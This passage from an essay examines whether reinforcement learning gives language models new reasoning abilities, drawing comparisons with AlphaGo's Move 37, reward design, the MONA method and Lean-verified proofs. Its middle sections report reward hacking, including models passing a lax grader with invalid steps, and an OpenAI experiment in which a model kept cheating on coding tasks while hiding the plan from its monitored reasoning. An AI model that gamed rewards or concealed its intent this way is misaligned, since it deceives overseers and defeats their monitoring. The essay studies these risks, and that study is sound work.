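Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, used a teacher instead. In each of three rounds, they identified problems at the edge of a model's ability, trained it on worked solutions to 20 of them, and then applied reinforcement learning. Across five models, ordinary training lowered the share of problems solved within 256 tries by 0.5 percentage points, while the new method raised it by 9.8. Of the 538 cases in which a base model had failed to solve a problem within that limit, the new method solved 226. It also failed on about 38 problems that the base models had solved. Since the models learned to imitate the worked solutions, the gain reflects imitation and reinforcement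 learning combined.

Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) provide a more direct comparison in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*. They trained a small model to shorten strings of letters by applying fixed rules one at a time, such as replacing "dff" with "b". They then gave it problems that were too long to solve this way within the length limit. At the two hardest levels, the starting model solved none of 32 problems in 1,024 tries each. After reinforcement learning, it could solve problems at these levels within 16 tries. It had learned to combine several rules into one valid step, which it had never seen in its training examples.

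The researchers also trained a copy to imitate its own successful answers. It improved faster at first but then stopped improving. Imitation reinforces everything in a successful answer, including steps that break the rules but happen not to spoil the result. Reinforcement learning also uses the failures, so it can discourage steps that are common in wrong answers.

A larger model showed a similar pattern on problems about simplifying logical circuits. After reinforcement learning, it solved 57 of 160 problems that were too long for the step-by-step method, with 16 tries at each. Before reinforcement learning, it rarely solved any of them, even with 1,024 tries. It also applied one useful shortcut that no training example had demonstrated or training problem had required. By Yang's definition, though, many of these gains would probably count as finishing in time, because the difficulty came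 from the length limit. The model did discover new steps, but they were shorter routes to answers it could in principle have reached slowly.

The closest parallel to AlphaGo is a chess experiment. In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) trained language models on human games, then on examples of reasoning made up of possible continuations, and finally by reinforcement learning on puzzles. On easy puzzles, reinforcement learning mostly strengthened correct moves that the model already preferred. On hard ones, it sometimes raised a correct move into the model's top three when the model had previously given that move a probability below 5%. It also made some wrong moves more likely.

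A threshold of 5% is still 500 times the probability that AlphaGo's imitation network gave P10. The models also had no separate search program. They wrote out possible continuations before choosing a move, and after training they considered more alternatives but looked hardly any further ahead. Puzzles have one correct solution that a program can verify, whereas P10 was a matter of judgement.

Two other studies help explain why researchers disagree. In *Select and Improve* (2026), reinforcement learning taught a model when to work forwards through a problem and when to work backwards, but only if earlier examples had included both methods. In *Beyond Distribution Sharpening*, Mittal, Gagnon and Lajoie (2026) trained three small models only to favour the answers they were already most likely to give, which helped much less than rewarding correct answers. So even when reinforcement learning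 adds no new method, it does more than strengthen a model's existing preferences, because the reward provides information about which answers are right.

*Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey, describes a middle position, in which training improves selection where the base model already succeeds and may add new behaviour near the limit of the model's ability. The later evidence fits this view well. Reinforcement learning can only improve a model that occasionally succeeds or at least earns partial credit. AlphaGo always had successes to learn from in self-play, because one side wins every game.

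### When the score is not the goal

In Go, a move that makes a player more likely to win is a good move, however odd it looks, because winning is the goal. Elsewhere, the score a system is trained to raise usually stands in for something people want. Researchers call it reward hacking when a system raises the score without providing what people want.

Even Go has a small gap of this kind, the scoring technicality that the first adversary used against KataGo. The letter puzzles had a larger one. The program that gave the rewards checked the format and the final letter but not whether each step was legal, so a model could earn full marks with invalid steps. Mathematics problems with a single numerical answer have the same weakness, because a model can reach the right answer by guessing or through errors that cancel out. When Yue and colleagues read correct answers to the hardest contest problems,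 they found sound reasoning for four of the six problems that the trained model had solved.

Penalising reward hacking whenever it is visible can teach a model to hide it. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, Baker, Huizinga and colleagues (2025) describe an experiment at OpenAI in which they penalised a model when its written reasoning revealed a plan to cheat on programming tasks. After enough training, the model still cheated but had learned to leave the plan out of its reasoning, which made the cheating harder to detect.

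A successful reward hack and a move like P10 can look much the same to a supervisor, because both are unexpected and get a high score for reasons the supervisor can't see. The score is enough to justify the move in Go, but it isn't enough to justify an unexpected action in a task where the score may be misleading.

### The supervisor's dilemma

A supervisor who approves only what looks right would have rejected Move 37, but approving whatever scores well lets reward hacking through. How much these mistakes matter depends on how much a good surprise would help and how much damage a bad one would do.

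Suppose a strange action has probability *q* of being good. If it is good, it gains *G* over the best ordinary action, and if it is bad, it loses *L*. On average, approving it pays when

**q · G > (1 − q) · L**

In the earlier invented example, 15 of 20 strange-looking moves were good, so *q* is 75%. If a bad move loses five points, a good one has to gain more than about 1.7 points to make approval worthwhile. KataGo estimated that P10 gained almost nothing over Black's other good moves, so a cautious supervisor who vetoed it and let AlphaGo choose one of those would have lost very little.

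Relying on a supervisor's opinion does more harm in training than during a game, because a veto affects one move while a reward affects everything the program learns. If strong players had graded AlphaGo's moves by how sensible they looked, someone with Regan's first reaction would have marked P10 down, and the program would have learned to avoid such moves. Silver and Sutton call this "human prejudgement" and argue that it caps performance, because a system can't discover strategies that its graders underrate.

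One proposal is to let users give feedback on the results of a system's actions. A user might ask to get fitter, and the system would choose which measurements to reward, then adjust that choice based on how satisfied the user was. People would then judge an action by its consequences rather than by how it looks in advance. This works best when the results appear quickly, the user can recognise a bad one, and nothing irreversible has happened in the meantime. It would do little about harm that the user doesn't notice or that appears years later.

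DeepMind researchers Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) propose a more cautious method in *MONA*. They train a system to consider only the immediate reward for each step, which includes approval from a supervisor who considers where the step is likely to lead. The system therefore gains nothing from preparing a trick that would bring reward many steps later, unless the supervisor approves of the preparations. They tested the method on software development, loan applications and simple grid-based tasks.

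With this method, the system can't easily learn a step whose long-term value the supervisor fails to see. P10 is a good example, since its benefits might have taken 50 or 100 moves to appear. If Redmond had been the supervisor, he would have given it an uncertain response at best. The method gives up some of the discoveries that Silver and Sutton hope for to protect against long plans that nobody understands.

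Better tools would make the choice less stark. A supervisor with KataGo could have checked P10 in seconds and approved it, but KataGo didn't exist in 2016. Supervisors of the most capable systems are in much the same position as the commentators in Seoul, because they have no stronger system to check against.

### Proofs that a computer can check

In mathematics, people can confirm that a machine's unfamiliar argument is right, because checking a proof can be much easier than finding one. In Lean, a language for writing proofs, a computer verifies every step. It can check a proof that it couldn't have found, however strange the argument looks.

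On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. Alpöge found it with the company's AI, Claude, according to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (November 2026). The proof was 17 million lines long, far more than anyone could read in a day, yet the Lean community certified it as correct the next day, according to its own *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026). A 76,000-line version followed within the week.

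When a computer has checked a formal proof, mathematicians can know that the argument is correct before they understand it. They can then study it, try to simplify it, and have the computer confirm that the new version still works. Move 37 has no such proof, since even today's engines can only estimate how good it was.

People still have to make sure that the statement in Lean means what they think it means. If a definition is wrong, the checker may accept a valid proof of a different theorem, much as a system trained by reinforcement learning can score well without achieving the intended goal. But the statement and its definitions are far shorter than the proof, so human supervisors can concentrate on the part they can read.

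AlphaProof's solutions to new problems are hard to explain as repetition of what people had already written. But they don't settle the dispute about reinforcement learning, because AlphaProof learned from human proofs before it generated its own and, like AlphaGo, relied on search. To isolate what reinforcement learning contributed, researchers would have to train a version only on the human proofs, give it the same search and computing time, and see whether it could solve the problems too.
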